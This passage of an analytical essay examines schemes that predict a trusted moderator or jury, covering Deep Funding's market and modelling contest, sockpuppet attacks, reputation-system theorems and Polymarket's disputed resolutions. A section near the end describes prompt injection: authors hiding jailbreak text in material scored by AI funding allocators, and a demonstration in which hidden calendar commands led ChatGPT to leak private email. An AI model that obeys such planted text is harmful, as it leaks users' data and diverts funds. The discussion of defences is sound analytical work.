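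The organisers supplied about $44,000 so that people could trade easily, and got back about $38,000. Apart from any fees, the $6,000 difference presumably went to traders. Traders as a group can gain only by moving prices towards the final weights, so this suggests that they improved on the opening prices.

But they could have done that without beating the contest's models. A trader only has to be more accurate than the current price, which is easy if the opening price is poor. The subsidised traders were model builders, and entrants could submit the same weights to both the contest and the market. Traders could also profit by fitting weights to the published comparisons, because the market settled on the full set of about 700 and the contest's training data eventually included 407 of them.

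The contest and the market also had slightly different targets. Yeung and colleagues report that the market used Huber loss to calculate the jury's weights, while the contest used squared errors. One extreme answer can make the two results very different, as the three-project example shows. A fair test would score the market's closing prices and the models' weights on the same set of comparisons that nobody had seen before trading ended. The organisers held back some comparisons but don't seem to have published such a test.

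In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, David Gasquez describes asking nine language models to compare the projects, which gave him 612 comparisons. Weights based on these comparisons held first place on the public leaderboard most of the time, although he had used none of the jurors' answers. Adding those answers didn't improve his score. This suggests that language models can predict an expert jury fairly well without being trained on its answers. However, the public leaderboard predicted the final results poorly.

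### How the jurors answered

Descriptions of the jury data give different totals because they cover different periods and files. Allan Niemerg's *Lessons from Building Verdict*, for example, describes all the data collected in the first phase, before he built a new voting app.

| Comparisons | Jurors | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 611 | 51 | Votes from December 2024 to March 2025, with 402 on core projects and 209 on dependencies (kronosapiens) |
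| About 650 | 45 | The first phase of collection, lasting about nine months (Niemerg) |
| About 700 | Not given | The organisers' total for the trial |
| 628 | Not given | The trial data that the organisers later made public |
| 407 | 37 | The contest's training and public validation data (Gasquez) |

The organisers were still holding some comparisons back when they gave the figure of 628, which probably explains why it is below 700.

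When two jurors compared the same pair of core projects, they picked the same one 63% of the time. They agreed 89% of the time on dependencies, which are easier to tell apart because they range from critical components to minor scripts. Random choices would agree 50% of the time. kronosapiens based these figures on only 60 pairs of core projects and 28 pairs of dependencies, so the true rates could plausibly be 51–75% for core projects and 73–96% for dependencies. Jurors who spent longer on a comparison of core projects rarely reached a very different answer.

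Niemerg found a similar rate of disagreement, 40%, in the larger dataset. Jurors' median answer was a factor of 5, but the fitted weights implied a typical factor of only 1.8, so he concluded that jurors were exaggerating the differences.

They may have been, but disagreement alone could produce most of that gap. If two jurors disagree 40% of the time, about 72% of jurors are on the majority side of a typical comparison. Even if every juror correctly reported their own view as "five times", the opposing answers would partly cancel out, and the fitted factor would be $5^{0.72-0.28}$, or about 2.

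Extreme answers are a clearer problem. One juror rated Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, 999 times as valuable as Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. After the program reconciled this with the other answers, Solidity was due about a quarter of all the money. The juror's answer may account for much less than that, since Solidity would probably have done well anyway. A contestant called duemelin, who fitted weights directly to 374 of the training comparisons, got 10.5% for Solidity.

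Gasquez tested this kind of sensitivity by removing one juror at a time. Removing one juror, who had given 17 answers, changed the weights by 34% on average, while removing any other juror changed them by no more than about 5%. Nearly 80% of the pairs in his data had an answer from only one juror, so there was often no second answer to balance an extreme one.

### A second round with few jurors

The second round was run through Gitcoin, an organisation that funds open-source software, and had $350,000 to divide among 98 projects. The organisers used the winning model from the trial to choose 80 of 201 new candidates, then removed those that didn't meet the round's rules, leaving 53. The other 45 projects were Deep Funding's own software and 44 projects from the trial.

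The same model also set the market's opening prices. The closing prices were supposed to determine the split, but Gitcoin's *About This Round* allowed evaluators to overrule the market if they suspected manipulation or prices were very volatile. At the time of the status report, traders had traded only $1,500. If trading stayed that low, the market's weights would probably be close to the old model's predictions.

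Jurors were even harder to attract than traders. Niemerg's app, Verdict, opened to the public in December 2025, and Buterin helped publicise it. About three months later, roughly 50 people had logged in and 20 had finished. Most of the data came from people the programme's lead, Devansh Mehta, had contacted personally. Almost all the judgments about dependencies came from his meetings or calls with projects' maintainers.

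Niemerg thought the main problem was motivation rather than the app. Traders could earn money by predicting the jurors, but the jurors got only recognition. He suggested requiring each of the 98 projects to provide an evaluator before it could receive funds. That would probably work, and the evaluators would know a lot, but they would all have a financial interest in the result. Paying jurors a fixed fee seems a better first step.

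A committee of three also decided which comparisons had good enough explanations to count. Traders therefore had to predict both the jurors' answers and the committee's selection.

### AI suggestions and simulated jurors

Verdict showed jurors an AI-written summary of each project, which was its most popular feature. It also displayed an AI-generated answer next to each comparison, with a recommended winner and multiplier. Niemerg derived these answers from weights that Gasquez had published, and told the language model to depart from those weights less than 10% of the time. Gasquez was also a contestant. If jurors followed the suggestions, their decisions would move closer to his weights and to any similar model.

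For dependencies, the app filled in all the weights and asked maintainers to correct them. Maintainers typically changed perhaps four to seven entries. Anas explains in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* that he therefore made the pre-filled weights the main input to his predictions. In another contestant's model, a dependency's rank in the pre-filled list accounted for 60% of the inputs' total importance.

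The maintainers did make real changes to the pre-filled weights. On the three projects with published jury weights, Anas measured a total error of 1.04, which means the pre-filled weights would have sent about 17% of each project's money to different dependencies. The jury's weights for Prysm, one of Ethereum's main programs, gave exactly 20% to each of three dependencies, which looks like a person's decision. But nobody knows what the maintainers would have chosen without the suggestions. The organisers could find out by hiding them from a random half of the evaluators.

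Niemerg had also tried generating suggestions by having a language model imitate the ten most active jurors from the second round. The simulated jurors tended to choose option A when the options were in alphabetical order, and to answer "five times" however far apart the projects' weights were. Five had also been the real jurors' median answer in the first phase, so the model may have learned the typical answer but not when to give a different one. Gasquez's approach of asking several models for their own opinions seems more promising than asking one model to impersonate particular people.

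### Fitting the public leaderboard

A modelling contest's public leaderboard usually scores entries on part of the data, while the organisers keep the rest for the final ranking. Contestants can do well on the public part by learning its answers rather than how to predict the jury.

In the trial, one team joined with five hours left, fitted weights to all the available comparisons, including the validation data, and went straight to first place. The team knew it had overfitted. Another contestant's neural network was in the provisional top ten but earned no points on the final test.

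It happened again in the second round, much more visibly. On 3 June 2026 the organisers published the jury's weights for 50 of the 98 projects. A contestant called Achankun, who had spent three months reducing his error from 0.43 to 0.26, copied the 50 published weights, gave the other 48 projects almost no weight, and reached first place with an error of practically zero. Another contestant, wizofoz09, copied the same 50 weights but made serious estimates for the other 48, and also had an error of practically zero. The public score was therefore useless for judging predictions about those 48 projects.

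These 48 projects matter for the final result. A contestant called Ash gave about 21% of the total to 39 projects that still had no published comparisons. If Ash's figure is roughly right, Achankun's weights would send at least a fifth of the money to the wrong projects.

The public test in the dependencies contest was even narrower, covering only 3 of 83 projects. About a week before the end, the organisers published the jury's weights for those three as well. Ash studied where an earlier model had gone wrong on them, wrote the reasons into instructions for a language model, and cut the error from 0.36 to 0.075. That improvement is weak evidence of how well the method would work on the other 80 projects.

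*GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* describes a related, shorter contest, in which contestants had 36 hours to predict how much money projects would receive in an earlier Gitcoin round. The best of 11 models had an error of 0.016, compared with about 0.04 for random guesses. This is encouraging evidence that models can predict funding, but the contest didn't test whether they can predict a jury's verdict.

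### Were the market's prices more accurate than the models?

The closest thing to a direct comparison of models and markets comes from Ash, who entered the market's prices unchanged in the second contest. The prices had an error of 0.388, while Ash's best model reached 0.250 before the organisers published any of the jury's weights. The score is the sum of the absolute errors in all the weights, so half of it is the share of money that would go to the wrong projects, about 19% for the market and 13% for Ash's best model.

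Ash had improved the models over many submissions by watching the public score, which gave them an unfair advantage. But a later model had an estimated error of about 0.24 when Ash tested it on each published project after training it without that project. The models' lead therefore probably didn't come only from fitting the public score, although Ash had also tried many versions by then. An older model set the market's opening prices and there was little early trading, so the comparison may mostly show that newer models beat an older one.

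The contest also gave some clues about what helps a model predict this jury. Ash found that language models often correctly identified why a project mattered but poorly estimated how much weight jurors would give it. Asking for a percentage of the funding instead of a score from 0 to 100 helped reduce the estimated error from about 0.30 to 0.24. Counting how many other projects depended on each one did not help. Another contestant found that a ranking based on these dependency links had a slightly negative correlation with the jury's weights, because jurors favoured programs and specifications that few other projects depended on.

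The contest closed on 19 June 2026, and the market was due to settle after Gitcoin's next funding round. By late July the organisers hadn't posted a final ranking in the contest's discussion thread, and they don't seem to have published the market's settlement since.

In notes also titled *Deep Funding*, Gasquez asks why the organisers don't skip the market and divide the money using the jurors' comparisons. *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals* outlines a simple way to do this, which is to choose the weights that best match all the jurors' answers. The case for skipping the market seems strong for the core projects, because once jurors have compared a project with others, the comparisons already produce a weight for it. The market would then mainly help by smoothing out jurors' random errors.

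The case for prediction is much stronger for the dependencies, because the contest covered 3,677 weights and the jury could assess only a small fraction of them. Models or traders have to supply the rest. The most useful test would therefore be to pick some of those projects at random after trading closes, have their maintainers assign weights without seeing any suggestions, and compare those weights with the market's prices and the models' predictions.

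## How can the scheme be manipulated, and what defends it?

An attacker can mislead the model, push the market price or corrupt the moderator. Random checks, deposits and a charge for each new account make the first two attacks slower and more expensive. Defending against a moderator who can profit from the verdict is harder.

### Sockpuppets that train the model

Within days of Christiano's 2016 essay, Dai found a weakness in virtual moderation. An attacker sets up several sockpuppets and finds, or writes, comments that the moderator will probably hide. The sockpuppets vote on these comments in a fixed pattern, some always up and others always down, until the model learns to predict "hide" from that pattern. The attacker then has them vote the same way on a comment they want hidden.

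Suppose five sockpuppets always upvote bad comments and five always downvote them, and the model learns weights that together subtract 5 from a comment's log-odds of promotion. A good comment with a 95% chance of promotion has log-odds of 2.9. If the ten accounts vote on it the same way, its log-odds fall to −2.1 and its chance to 11%. On a site that only counted votes, the five upvotes and five downvotes would cancel out, so the learned weights make this attack possible.

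Rare random checks slow the attacker down. If the moderator would hide 500 of a forum's 10,000 monthly comments but checks only a random 1% of them, the attacker gets only about five useful verdicts a month from other people's bad comments. A forum loses some of this protection if it sends disputed comments to the moderator first, because the attacker can make a comment look disputed by casting five votes each way.

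Christiano acknowledged the attack Dai described, but replied that the regret bound still limits the average damage from hostile votes. He added that an attacker who can post unlimited junk already makes the worst case arbitrarily bad, and that including the voting pattern probably lowers the total error because it helps the model recognise the junk. He thought the main harm was a new incentive to post junk that is hard to detect.

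High average accuracy can hide this kind of harm. If the model correctly hides 1,000 junk comments and wrongly hides 20 good ones, 98% of its decisions to hide are correct, but the 20 might be everything one critic wrote that month. A commenter on Dai's post argued that a member who maliciously downvotes someone 1% of the time still gives useful judgments the other 99%, so the system benefits overall. That is true of overall accuracy, but the person they downvote is still harmed.

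The pattern has less effect if honest users also downvote the junk, because their votes already predict the verdict. But an attacker could use AI to generate so much junk that regular users stop voting on it. This took some effort in 2016, but Christiano expected sophisticated manipulation to become easier as AI improved, and thought automated participants with their own agendas might greatly outnumber people online within a decade or two.

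One commenter thought the analysis had overlooked an attacker because it began with a threat model, a list of what attackers want and can do. Security engineers usually start with such a list and then show that a system is safe against everything on it, which the commenter thought makes people overlook anything missing from it. The missing attacker here wants the power to hide particular comments on a forum that otherwise works, and can post as well as vote. Another commenter defended threat models because a bored teenager and an intelligence agency call for different precautions. Christiano said he hadn't used a threat model. He thought a forum could try the idea, since the stakes were low and existing sites were already insecure.

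It seems sensible to look for attacks before writing the list, and to keep looking afterwards. A forum could also test what the model has learned by recalculating each decision without the votes of small groups of accounts that often vote on the same comments. If removing ten accounts changes a comment's chance of promotion from 11% to 95%, the moderator should review the comment.

### Deposits, costly accounts and identity

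Christiano told Dai that the author's deposit fixed the problem, not the prediction market. An attacker who posts junk loses a deposit each time the moderator reviews one of the comments, so teaching the model costs the attacker one deposit per verdict.

An attacker would lose little with Buterin's suggested deposit of 50 cents. With a 1% review rate, they would need to post about 1,000 comments to get ten verdicts, which would tie up $500 for a day or two but lose them only $5. A $50 deposit would raise the loss to $500 but drive away nearly everyone else. Christiano suggested setting the charge by how likely a post is to be spam, so that friends of trusted users could post more cheaply.

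Requiring a deposit from authors also doesn't stop sockpuppets from voting on other people's bad comments. To prevent that, the forum has to make accounts hard to get. Christiano thought the most workable approach was to rely mostly on existing relationships, such as Facebook friendships, and let strangers join by paying a modest fee or proving their identity. He estimated that if at least 10% of users are honest, each of them might have to deal with about ten bad responses, which is tolerable. He doubted that a forum could count on even 10% without some barrier to new accounts.

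### What Christiano's theorems guarantee

Christiano's research at Berkeley was about exactly this kind of limit. Christiano (2014), in *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems*, considered $N$ accounts that meet in pairs over $T$ rounds. In each round the two decide, using a shared protocol, whether to interact, and each then gains or loses up to $\rho$. An account can also stand for an item such as a film, which always agrees to interact. The benchmark, $\mathrm{OPT}(H)$, is what a group $H$ of honest users would have received if they had known each other from the start and dealt only with each other. The protocol guarantees them an expected total of at least

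$$\mathrm{OPT}(H)-O\!\left(\rho\sqrt[3]{NT^2}\right),$$

where $O$ hides a constant. It does so for every honest group at once, so groups with incompatible tastes can share a site.

The protocol keeps a table of the probability that each pair of accounts should interact, which starts at 100% for every pair. After each round, a learning algorithm adjusts the table by joining some accounts together and cutting others apart. The algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed adjustment of this kind. No honest group can therefore be far below its benchmark, because if one were, joining all its members to each other and cutting them off from everyone else would improve the results substantially.

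With $k=T/N$ rounds per account, each hostile account can cause honest users a total loss of about $\rho k^{2/3}$. Christiano also proved that no protocol can guarantee a loss below about $\rho k^{1/2}$, because honest users must lose about that much before they can identify a manipulator statistically. At 1,000 rounds per account, ignoring constants, these losses are 100 and 32 times the largest possible loss from a single interaction.

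The theorem therefore doesn't require an honest majority, but the damage it allows grows with every hostile account. If half of the accounts are honest, the bound on an honest user's average loss is $0.2\rho$ per round after 1,000 rounds per account. If only a tenth are honest, the bound is $\rho$, which guarantees nothing, and lowering it to $0.1\rho$ takes a million rounds per account. An attacker who can create accounts for free can keep the honest share as low as they like, so the theorem is useful only if an account costs more than the damage it can do.

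Christiano's doctoral thesis, *Manipulation-resistant Online Learning* (2017), improved on this for sites that know which users are connected. In this version, a program makes each decision for one user, who then reports how bad the result was. Honest users do nearly as well as if they had identified each other in advance and pooled their data. If a share $m$ of users are manipulative and each user faces $k$ decisions, the additional loss per user is roughly $\sqrt{km}$. With a social network, $m$ becomes the share of honest users' friendships that are with manipulators, which is usually much smaller.

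| Additional loss per decision, ignoring constants | 1 decision per user | 100 decisions per user |
|---|---|---|
| Half of all users are manipulative, no social network | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| 1% of honest users' friendships lead to manipulators | 0.10 | 0.01 |

This supports Christiano's advice to rely on outside relationships, at least as long as honest users refuse friend requests from strangers. The thesis also criticised sites that depend on keeping their algorithms secret, and sites that detect manipulators by account age or review wording, which a patient attacker can fake.

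Neither result covers virtual moderation directly, because both measure honest users' own experiences and have no moderator whose verdict counts as correct. Christiano said he hadn't analysed virtual moderation under these assumptions, though he expected it was possible. The 2014 bound also fits a forum poorly because every comment counts as another account, and most comments get few readers. It assumes verifiable identities, and some honest users might do better by departing from the protocol. Steinhardt and colleagues proved that a site can tolerate a hostile majority of raters if it also has a manager's own ratings, a setting closer to a forum with spot checks.

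### Buying a price

Anyone willing to lose money can move a market price. Suppose a spammer's comment has a 90% chance of being hidden, and the forum hides everything above 50%. With Hanson's market maker and $b$ at $10, the spammer can push the price down to 50% and keep the comment visible. If the moderator judges every comment, this trade loses $3.68 on average, and a trader who then moves the price back to 90% gains the same amount on average. The spammer in effect pays someone to undo the manipulation each time. For this reason, Buterin expected very few attempts to succeed, and he pointed out that the failed ones help to fund the market.

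This defence depends on how soon somebody notices the spam. If visibility is worth $10 an hour to the spammer, he profits once the comment stays up for more than 22 minutes. The defence is much weaker if the forum refunds trades on unchecked comments. If 1% of comments are checked, the spammer's expected loss and the corrector's expected profit both fall to about four cents, and the spammer breaks even after 13 seconds. Paying 100 times as much on checked comments restores the original figures.

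Thin markets are the most vulnerable to manipulation. In Deep Funding's second round, each percentage point of weight was worth $3,500 to a project, more than twice the total value of the trades that Deep Funding's organisers had reported.

People may also place bets to move a market's odds for publicity. Inkl's *Polymarket faces fresh insider trading scrutiny* (2026) describes an investigation by the newspaper Haaretz into an account that bet about $40,000 on Benjamin Netanyahu remaining Israel's prime minister after the October election. Haaretz suggested that such bets might be meant to influence the odds. But the same account had reportedly made $200,000 by correctly predicting a ceasefire, so its owner may just have expected to win again.

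A forum can make manipulation more expensive by increasing $b$ or by acting on the average price over the last half hour. A larger $b$ requires a larger subsidy, and averaging delays the removal of real spam. To protect comments nobody is watching, the forum could also act on a model's estimate until several independent traders have moved the price.

### Moderators who can profit from the verdict

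One commenter warned Dai that a market would attract people who wanted to make money from their influence over the moderators. Christiano was optimistic about dealing with traders who overspend to move a price, but conceded that influence over moderators seemed harder to address convincingly.

A moderator who bets has a reason to give surprising verdicts. If traders put the chance of a "hide" verdict at 5%, a $5 bet on "hide" at that price pays $100, and the moderator can guarantee the win by choosing "hide". Someone else could place the same bet and bribe the moderator with a share of the profit. This is more tempting when the forum pays more to keep forecasters honest despite rare checks. A trader who correctly moves a price from 50% to 80% earns $4.70 in the basic market, but $470 if the forum multiplies payments by 100.

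Even a moderator who never bets can leak a verdict to someone who does. Fortune (2026) reported that a week-old account on Polymarket, a site where people bet cryptocurrency on world events, made over $400,000 by betting that Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, would leave office. The account bet shortly before US forces captured him, and many people suspected insider trading. Insider bets make a price more accurate in the short run, but other forecasters will stop taking part if they keep losing to people who already know the answer.

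Making the moderator an organisation, as Buterin suggested, may not help, because more people can leak its decisions. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* found stronger signs of insider trading in markets where a group decided the outcome, including more successful long-shot bets and more winning bets in the last hour. These signs could also come from skill. The paper also found a few accounts with perfect records in markets on individuals' decisions.

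### How Polymarket's disputes show the problem

Polymarket's main platform sends disputed questions to holders of UMA, a cryptocurrency from a separate project. Somebody proposes an outcome, which stands unless others dispute it. After two disputes the token holders vote, one vote per token, and the losing side forfeits some of its tokens to the winners. Like a trusted moderator, the token holders rarely have to decide. *Polymarket’s Most Contentious Debates Are Being Decided by Anonymous Crypto Votes* (Devor, 2026) reports that, according to Polymarket, 0.21% of its markets had reached a vote in the past year.

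Devor describes a $12 million market on whether Donald Trump would talk to Xi Jinping in March 2026. Trump told reporters he had, but Chinese state media never confirmed it. On the evening of 29 March, the odds of "yes" rose as high as 96.5% without any news. A UMA holder with roughly 10% of the vote had announced on the chat service Discord that they were voting "yes". Polymarket then declared there was no consensus of credible reporting. Dozens of voters switched sides, the odds flipped, and the market resolved to "no".

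The traders were evidently predicting the voters' decision rather than the phone call itself. One trader, RememberAmalek, has openly said that he bets on UMA's resolutions instead of the underlying facts. Past rulings help traders predict new ones. The Defiant reported that in May 2025 UMA's voters decided that an outfit the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, wore was not a suit. When they voted on a $242 million market about whether he would wear one before July, about 93% of the votes in each of three rounds went against "yes", according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*.

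In a scheme for predicting a trusted moderator, people are supposed to bet on what the moderator will decide. UMA's voters are also betting on each other, because they earn money by voting with the majority. This brings back the weakness of paying people to agree. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, notes that voters might be afraid to vote for the truth if a large holder visibly backs the wrong outcome. It found that five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes. In the Trump–Xi market, the voters followed Polymarket, which in practice made the company the moderator.

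Many voters also have money on the result. Devor checked a random sample of 50 disputed markets and found voters with active bets in 36 of them. All of those voters had voted in line with their bets. A Wall Street Journal investigation, summarised by The Defiant (2026), found a voter with a stake in the result in only about one dispute in five. The gap is too large to be sampling error, so the two analyses probably covered different periods or traced accounts differently. Someone who honestly believes the answer is "no" will bet and vote that way, so voting in line with a bet doesn't prove corruption. UMA's founder, Hart Lambur, said the votes Devor identified had not changed any result.

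Polymarket's defence is that voters lose tokens for incorrect votes. But UMA counts a vote as incorrect when it differs from the majority's, so the penalty offers no protection against a corrupt majority. In March 2025 UMA's voters accepted that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States when it had not. In Cointelegraph's report, a security researcher blamed a token holder with 25% of the votes, while a Polymarket user blamed negligence.

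*The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and appeal to a more trusted reviewer. The reviewer could take the stake of those who voted incorrectly and use it to compensate traders. The system would accept a disputed market only if the stake needed to control its vote was at least as large as the possible gain from a false result. If an attacker could gain $1 million and needed 65% of the votes, voters would have to stake at least $1.54 million in total.

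In simulations with past Polymarket disputes, rewards of up to about $120 were enough to attract voters in 99% of the markets the system accepted, under the paper's baseline assumptions. The design still depends on an honest final reviewer and on questions with a clear answer, so it would help more with the dispute over the mineral deal than with the one over the suit. Most disputes probably involve no manipulation, since Liu and colleagues found that more than half arose because somebody proposed an outcome too early.

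A forum has simpler options because its stakes are smaller. It can ban moderators from betting, limit how much anyone can win on one comment, and choose the comments for review only after betting closes. If it also draws a different moderator for each review and keeps the name secret until the verdict, a briber would have to pay every moderator in advance. A second moderator could independently repeat a few reviews, especially those where the verdict was far from the market's prediction. None of this stops a moderator from betting through a friend's account, so the limit on winnings is probably the most important protection.

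### Text written to fool AI predictors

Authors can also manipulate a predictor that reads text by including instructions to it in what they write. In September 2025 Buterin warned that if an AI system allocates funding, people will put a jailbreak (text that gets a model to ignore its instructions) and "gimme all the money" in as many places as they can. ForkLog's *Vitalik Buterin warns against naive AI governance in crypto* (2025) explains that he was responding to a demonstration by Eito Miyamura, who had hidden commands in a calendar invitation. When the user asked ChatGPT to check the calendar, it followed the commands and leaked private email.

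Buterin's remedy was his open competition between models, with a human jury to check them. Text that distorts one model's output may not affect another's, and both the models' developers and outside observers have a reason to look for such failures. Suppose four models estimate a project's share of the funding at 2%, but hidden text causes a fifth to estimate it at 60%. The average is 13.6%, but the median is still 2%. In a market, anyone who noticed the error could profit by selling the overpriced project.

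How much this helps depends on how different the models are. If four of the five run on the same underlying language model, one text could fool all four and so distort the median. Jurors who judge the randomly chosen items should also read the original material rather than AI-written summaries. Deep Funding's voting app showed jurors such summaries of projects, so a text that fooled the summariser could also have influenced the people who were supposed to catch the mistake.

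Sreeram Kannan, the founder of the crypto project EigenLayer, disagreed with Buterin on two points. He expected developers to solve jailbreaks fairly quickly, and he thought markets were a weak way to fund public goods because no future event reveals which project most deserved the money. A jury's verdict gives the market something definite to predict, although the jury may be wrong.

Even if developers eliminate hidden commands, authors can still learn which tone or phrases a model scores highly. In 2016, Christiano gave this as one reason to rely on users' behaviour. Votes may be worth collecting even where they add little to a model's accuracy on ordinary comments, because an author who has fooled the text model would also have to win over readers or run sockpuppets. When the text model's prediction conflicts with the votes, the forum has a good reason to ask the moderator.

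## What if the trusted moderator is inconsistent or wrong?

A moderator might hide a comment on Monday and keep an almost identical one on Friday, which is random inconsistency, or noise. The same moderator might also always be too harsh on sarcasm, which is systematic bias. A predictor can remove much of the noise because it predicts what the moderator usually decides, but it will reproduce the bias.

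The economist Sendhil Mullainathan describes both problems in the US justice system: different judges treat the same type of defendant very differently, the same judge's decisions vary from day to day, and many decisions are predictably wrong.

### The noise ceiling

Noise limits how accurate a prediction can look. Suppose jurors choose between two options, every choice is equally difficult, and each juror independently picks the underlying verdict (the option most jurors would favour) with probability $q$. Two jurors agree if both pick it or both miss it, so their rate of agreement is

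$$A=q^2+(1-q)^2,\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}.$$

When two Deep Funding jurors made the same core comparison, they agreed 63% of the time, so $q$ is about 75.5%. This is the noise ceiling, because even a predictor that always found the underlying verdict would match a single juror only that often.

A predictor that matched single jurors 70% of the time would therefore find the underlying verdict about 89% of the time. If it finds the verdict with probability $a$, it matches a juror with probability $aq+(1-a)(1-q)$, which is 70% when $a$ is about 89%.

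The ceiling is only as reliable as the agreement rate, and Deep Funding's data has so few repeated pairs that the ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 85%. It is lower still if some comparisons are harder than others. If jurors always agreed on 26% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest, they would still agree 63% of the time, but no predictor could match a single juror more often than that.

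A predictor given the identity of the juror who will answer can exceed the ceiling, because some disagreement comes from lasting differences in taste. *Venire* gave its model the moderator's identity for this reason. A forum with a single moderator can measure the noise by asking them to judge some old comments again. If they repeat 90% of their decisions, the formula gives a ceiling of about 95%. Van Nostrand's verdicts on the history book changed little when she reconsidered them, so her ceiling was probably high, although she may have remembered her first answers.

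Noise also slows training. With $q$ at 75.5%, each user's votes look only about half as informative as they are, and a model needs roughly four times as many verdicts to learn from them. Under the same assumptions, a panel would reduce the noise. The majority of three jurors would give the underlying verdict 85% of the time, and the majority of five 90%, but each spot check would take three or five people's time.

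### Can a model be better than the person it imitates?

Psychologists have studied this question since the 1960s by comparing experts with simple models of those experts. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the judgments of 29 clinical psychologists on 861 psychiatric patients. Each psychologist rated how likely each patient was to be psychotic rather than neurotic, based on the patient's 11 scores from a personality test. Goldberg then fitted a weighted sum of the 11 scores to each psychologist's ratings, without using the patients' actual diagnoses.

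The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the typical model's. The model was more accurate than the psychologist it imitated in 86% of cases. Even when Goldberg built the models from about 86 patients and tested them on the other 775, they were more accurate 72% of the time.

His explanation was that a model keeps a judge's policy, meaning the way they weigh the evidence, and drops the random error caused by boredom, tiredness or distraction. The effect is easy to see in an equation. If $r_{\text{model}}$ is the model's correlation with the truth and $R$ is its correlation with the judge's ratings, the judge's own correlation with the truth is

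$$r_{\text{judge}}=r_{\text{model}}R+u,$$

where $u$ is the contribution of any useful judgment that the model misses. For the typical psychologist, $R$ was 0.77. Departures from the weighted sum therefore cost about 0.07, but they also included useful judgment worth about 0.05. The model's advantage was the small difference between the two.

Averaging the psychologists' judgments worked better than modelling each psychologist separately. The average of all 29 reached 0.35, and a model of that average reached only 0.33, because averaging had already removed most of the noise. A forum that had a large panel judge every comment would gain little accuracy from a model, but no forum can afford that.

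Research on graduate admissions casts doubt on the idea that these models do well because they capture the judge's policy. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) describes Dawes's 1971 study of psychology students at the University of Oregon. A model of the admissions committee, based on test scores, earlier grades and the selectivity of each student's previous college, predicted teachers' later ratings of the students better than the committee's own ratings did.

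But Dawes and a colleague also tried models with random weights. They fixed only the direction of each weight, so that better grades always counted in a student's favour.

| Judges and task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists diagnosing patients | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Illinois students predicting grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
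| Oregon students predicting grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Oregon admissions committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The numbers are average correlations with the real outcome. Random weights did about as well as the models of the judges or better, and equal weights beat both. Experts seem to know which facts matter and in which direction, but their exact weights add little. The committee's 0.19 is weak evidence on its own because it covers only 23 of the 111 students. The committee had also admitted all of them, which probably made its ratings look less informative than they were.

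Later reviews support the general finding but suggest a smaller gain for experts. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined results from 259 tasks, many of them laboratory experiments. The judges' average correlation with the truth was 0.55, and the estimated correlation for models of the judges was 0.64. The models' advantage was larger when the judges were inconsistent or inexperienced, and smaller when they had to find the relevant facts themselves.

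Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016) limited *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* to 52 tasks that resembled real decisions. The models did better in 42 of them, with an average gain of 0.07. For experts the gain was only 0.03, and the 95% interval included zero. The gain was also 0.03 for tasks where the correct answer was itself somebody's opinion. These tasks are the most like moderation, but there were only four of them.

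The largest test comes from bail hearings in New York City. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained one model to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court and another to predict which defendants judges would jail. The second model, which they called the predicted judge, used no information about what defendants did after release.

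They started with the people whom the most lenient fifth of judges had released, and asked whom to jail next. The second most lenient fifth jailed 6.6 percentage points more defendants and had 9.9% fewer failures to appear. If the predicted judge had chosen the same number of extra people to jail, failures to appear would have fallen by 13.4%, and if the model trained on defendants' behaviour had chosen them, by 20.1%.

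Combining many judges' opinions could explain part of the predicted judge's success, but models trained on one judge's cases also did better than the real judges. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* attributes this to details missing from the court data, such as a defendant's demeanour, which seem to have influenced judges too much. Judges may also have cared about things other than whether defendants would appear in court, such as their jobs or families.

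No later event shows whether a forum was right to hide a comment, as a missed court date can for a bail decision. At best, a model can match the moderator's considered view more closely than one hurried verdict does. If a model matches that view 90% of the time, the moderator's first verdict matches it 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, the two will conflict on 14% of comments. The moderator will have made the mistake in about a third of those conflicts, so it would be worth asking the moderator to look again before anyone corrects the model.

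### Do traders price out the jury's mistakes?

Yeung and colleagues make a similar argument for Deep Funding's market. The jury's result for a project is $w+b+e$, where $w$ is the share of the money the project deserves, $b$ is the jury's bias towards it and $e$ is the jury's random error. Traders can't predict $e$, so it doesn't affect the price. If traders knew the jurors well, they would trade until the price was $w+b$. But if the organisers choose the jurors late or hide their names, traders don't know $b$ either, and Yeung and colleagues expect the price to settle at $w$.

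This works only for biases that differ between potential jurors. Suppose a project deserves 10% of the money, but half of the potential jurors would give it 13% and the other half would give it 7%. If the organisers draw the jury from one half without revealing which, informed traders will price the project at about 10%, which is closer to the right share than either jury's figure. If every potential juror would give it 13%, traders will expect 13%, and the price will include the whole bias.

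Deep Funding's jurors came largely from one professional community, and the organisers published many of their answers. The jurors' preference for programs and specifications over widely used dependencies may be good judgment about what Ethereum needs, or it may be a bias that Ethereum's developers share. The market can't show which it is, because traders earn the same profit for predicting the jurors' decisions in either case.

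Models of judges have the same limitation. Goldberg quoted a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that a model will repeat any misconception the judges share about the evidence. The problem is worst in a forum with one named moderator. Publishing the moderator's past verdicts makes predictions more accurate, but forecasters also learn the biases in those verdicts.

The organisers can reduce shared bias only by changing who might judge. Yeung and colleagues suggest mixing specialists with generalists and prioritising scores that both groups agree on. A forum could also ask a few people from outside its usual circle to judge a random sample, then look for topics on which they consistently disagree with the moderator. It could then review the moderator's decisions on those topics, though the disagreement wouldn't prove that the moderator was wrong.

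### Verdicts that follow the prediction

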